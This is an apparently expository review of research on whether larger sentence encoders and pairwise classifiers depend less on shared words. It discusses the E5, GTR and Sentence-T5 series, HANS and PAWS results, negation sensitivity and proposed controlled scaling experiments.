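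The E5 family also shows how much training can matter at a fixed size. A second version of the large model takes an instruction with each text and was trained on additional synthetic data. It scored 88.2 percent on ALEE, compared with 85.4 for the ordinary large version, and 50.3 on measurements, compared with 39.2. The 11.1-point gain on measurements is almost three times the gain from base to large.

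Sentence Smith includes a cleaner comparison, between sentence-t5-large and gtr-t5-large. Both encoders are built on the large version of Google's T5 and average their token vectors. When Li and colleagues tested them on the triplets with ChatGPT paraphrases, they scored 0.803 and 0.576 respectively on a measure that combines triplet accuracy with AUC. The two differ mainly in the last stage of training, which used natural language inference data with contradictions for sentence-t5-large and search data for gtr-t5-large.

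Size seems to matter in that test too. MiniLM-L12, with 33 million parameters, scored 0.559, and all-mpnet-base-v2 scored 0.692. Both were trained on the same mixture of more than a billion pairs, but all-mpnet-base-v2 also has embeddings twice as long and started from a different language model.

In an example from Cao, tripling an encoder's size did little to reduce the bias. Human raters gave the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and its partner a similarity score of 0.96, and Cao also wrote a negated version of the sentence. In the GTE, BGE and E5 families, the negation was closer to the original sentence than the partner was, in both the base and the large encoder. The margin fell from 0.12 in the base encoder to 0.09 in the large one for GTE, and from 0.08 to 0.05 for BGE, but stayed at 0.03 for E5.

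### T5 encoders with a fixed vector length

The best-controlled comparisons of size come from two series that Google built on T5, each with versions of 110 million, 335 million, 1.24 billion and 4.8 billion parameters. *Large Dual Encoders Are Generalizable Retrievers* (Ni, Qu and colleagues, 2021) describes the GTR series, which was trained for search. Every GTR version uses the same two billion question-answer pairs, batch size and average pooling, and produces an embedding of 768 dimensions.

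This design addressed a common belief that a single vector of fixed length limits what an encoder can learn, however large the network. But on 18 search tests that the models had not trained on, the average score (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.416 for the smallest GTR model to 0.458 for the largest. BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query, scored 0.423, so the smallest GTR model did slightly worse than word matching and the larger ones did better.

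The Sentence-T5 series follows a similar design but finishes training on inference data. Ni, Hernández Ábrego and colleagues (2021) report in *Sentence-T5* that the average rank correlation on the standard STS sets was 83.3 for the smallest version and 85.0 for the largest. Adding the question-answer stage to the smallest model's training raised its score from 81.9 to 83.3, so a 44-fold increase in size improved the score about as much as one extra training stage.

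Neither result is much evidence about near-copies, which HEROS tests with one-word edits. When Chiang and colleagues ran both series on HEROS, misspelled sentences moved closer to their originals as the models grew, until a typo lowered the score no more than a synonym did. The synonym scores hardly changed. Larger T5 encoders are thus better at recognising misspelled words and depend less on exact wording, but this finding concerns single words, not how they combine.

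Sensitivity to negation depended on the training data instead, since only the Sentence-T5 series, with its inference data, reacted strongly.

A very small encoder may still lack the capacity to learn the distinctions in its training data. Among the encoders trained on paraphrases, only MiniLM-L3 rated negated sentences as more similar to the originals than sentences with synonyms substituted. Chiang and colleagues suggest that its 17 million parameters and 384 embedding dimensions are too few. But TinyBERT-L6 has fewer parameters, MiniLM-L6 has the same number of dimensions, and both were sensitive to negation after the same training. So neither property alone can explain the failure. The cause may be the two combined, or that MiniLM-L3 has only three layers.

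### Where larger models do rely less on overlap

The strongest evidence that size reduces reliance on shared words comes from pairwise models. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, trained base and large versions of three language models to classify pairs of texts. One task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first. They tested the models trained on this task on HANS, a collection of pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first. The second sentence follows in half of the pairs but not in the rest, which include role swaps such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors".

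A model that accepts any pair with high overlap gets the first half right and the second half wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each half after one and six passes through the training data.

| Model | Passes | Sentence follows | Sentence does not follow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 1 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 50.5 |
| BERT large | 1 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 59.4 |
| BERT base | 6 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 52.8 |
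| BERT large | 6 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 75.3 |
| RoBERTa base | 1 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa large | 1 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 90.6 |
| RoBERTa base | 6 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 87.4 |
| RoBERTa large | 6 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 96.0 |

The large versions did better in every comparison. RoBERTa large had almost solved the test after six passes, but its accuracy on ordinary validation data was only about two points above that of the base version, so standard benchmarks would have shown little of the difference.

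Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on overlap by the gap between the two halves, but this measure can mislead. Longer training cut the gap for BERT base from 93.7 points to 18.5, but it mostly replaced one kind of error with another. The model's average of 52.8 percent is barely better than guessing.

Size helped much less on PAWS, the collection of word-swapped sentence pairs. After six epochs of training on ordinary Quora pairs, RoBERTa base recognised 21.9 percent of the non-paraphrases and RoBERTa large 23.9 percent. The best model, ELECTRA large, reached an overall accuracy of 56.6 percent, less than it would have reached by always answering "not a paraphrase". Adding PAWS pairs to BERT's training helped far more than this threefold increase in size.

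Bandel and colleagues suspect that large models learn more from rare examples, such as the fewer than 0.1 percent of entailment training pairs that contradict the overlap rule. To check whether this ability comes from pre-training, they compared how well base and large language models predicted 3,000 unseen sentences. The large models' perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 4 to 8 percent lower on probable sentences and 15 to 33 percent lower on improbable ones. This evidence is indirect, since predicting unusual sentences is not the same as learning from unusual training pairs.

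### Why one vector per text may change the result

A pairwise model can use extra layers to compare the two texts and base its judgment on any mismatch in roles. The training labels directly reward the right judgment, even when word order is the only clue.

A sentence encoder has no such step. Its extra layers can improve each embedding, but cosine similarity combines the two embeddings in the same way at every size. In the simplified calculation that splits an embedding into a word part and a role part, a paraphrase outranks a role swap only if the role part is long enough to offset the difference in wording. A larger network could help by matching synonyms better, which would shrink that difference, or by lengthening the role part. Synonym scores on HEROS are nearly constant, so they show no sign of better matching, at least for single words. There is also little reason to expect contrastive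 training to lengthen the role part when its negatives differ from the source in topic.

Deng's PAWS results fit this account. E5-Mistral, an encoder with seven billion parameters, did worse than the much smaller mpnet-base, while language models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters separated the pairs well when given both sentences together. The two encoders that Rizwan and colleagues tested on captions also made errors, despite having 8 and 12 billion parameters.

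The account is still a hypothesis, because pairwise models and encoders also differ in their training data and loss. Bandel and colleagues trained their models on labelled judgments, while most encoders learn from matching pairs. A large encoder might learn word order from rare examples just as well if its training data contained them.

### Why leaderboards cannot settle the question, and what could

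Models on a leaderboard differ in training data, pooling, vector length and input format as well as size. On the multilingual MTEB in June 2025, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B scored 64.3, ahead of three older encoders with seven billion parameters each, which scored between 56.3 and 62.5. The ranking does not show whether those three would have scored even lower at a smaller size.

A better experiment could start with the GTR and Sentence-T5 models, which come in the same four sizes but were trained differently. Researchers could test all eight on English triplets whose paraphrases share few words with their sources, and report results on role swaps separately. If accuracy on role swaps rose with size in both series, the improvement would probably come from size, whereas a difference mainly between the two series would probably come from training data.

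A fuller version would train new encoders from one family of language models, with the same text pairs, pooling and vector length at every size. Each size would need several runs with different random seeds, and its own learning rate and training time, since settings that suit a small network may hold back a large one. The experiment could then set the share of role swaps among the hard negatives to 0, 0.1, 1 and 10 percent. If large encoders learn more from rare examples, their advantage should be greatest at the low shares and shrink as the examples become common.

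The same language models should also be trained as pairwise models on the same data. If larger size reduced bias in the pairwise models but not in the encoders, the likely obstacle would be representing each sentence as a single vector and comparing the vectors by cosine. If it reduced bias equally in both, the difference between today's encoders and the models of Bandel and colleagues would more likely come from how they were trained.

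The Qwen3 encoders allow an easier partial check because users can choose the embedding length. Repeating ALEE with all three models' embeddings cut to 1,024 dimensions would show how much of the 11-point gain from the smallest to the largest model depends on longer vectors.
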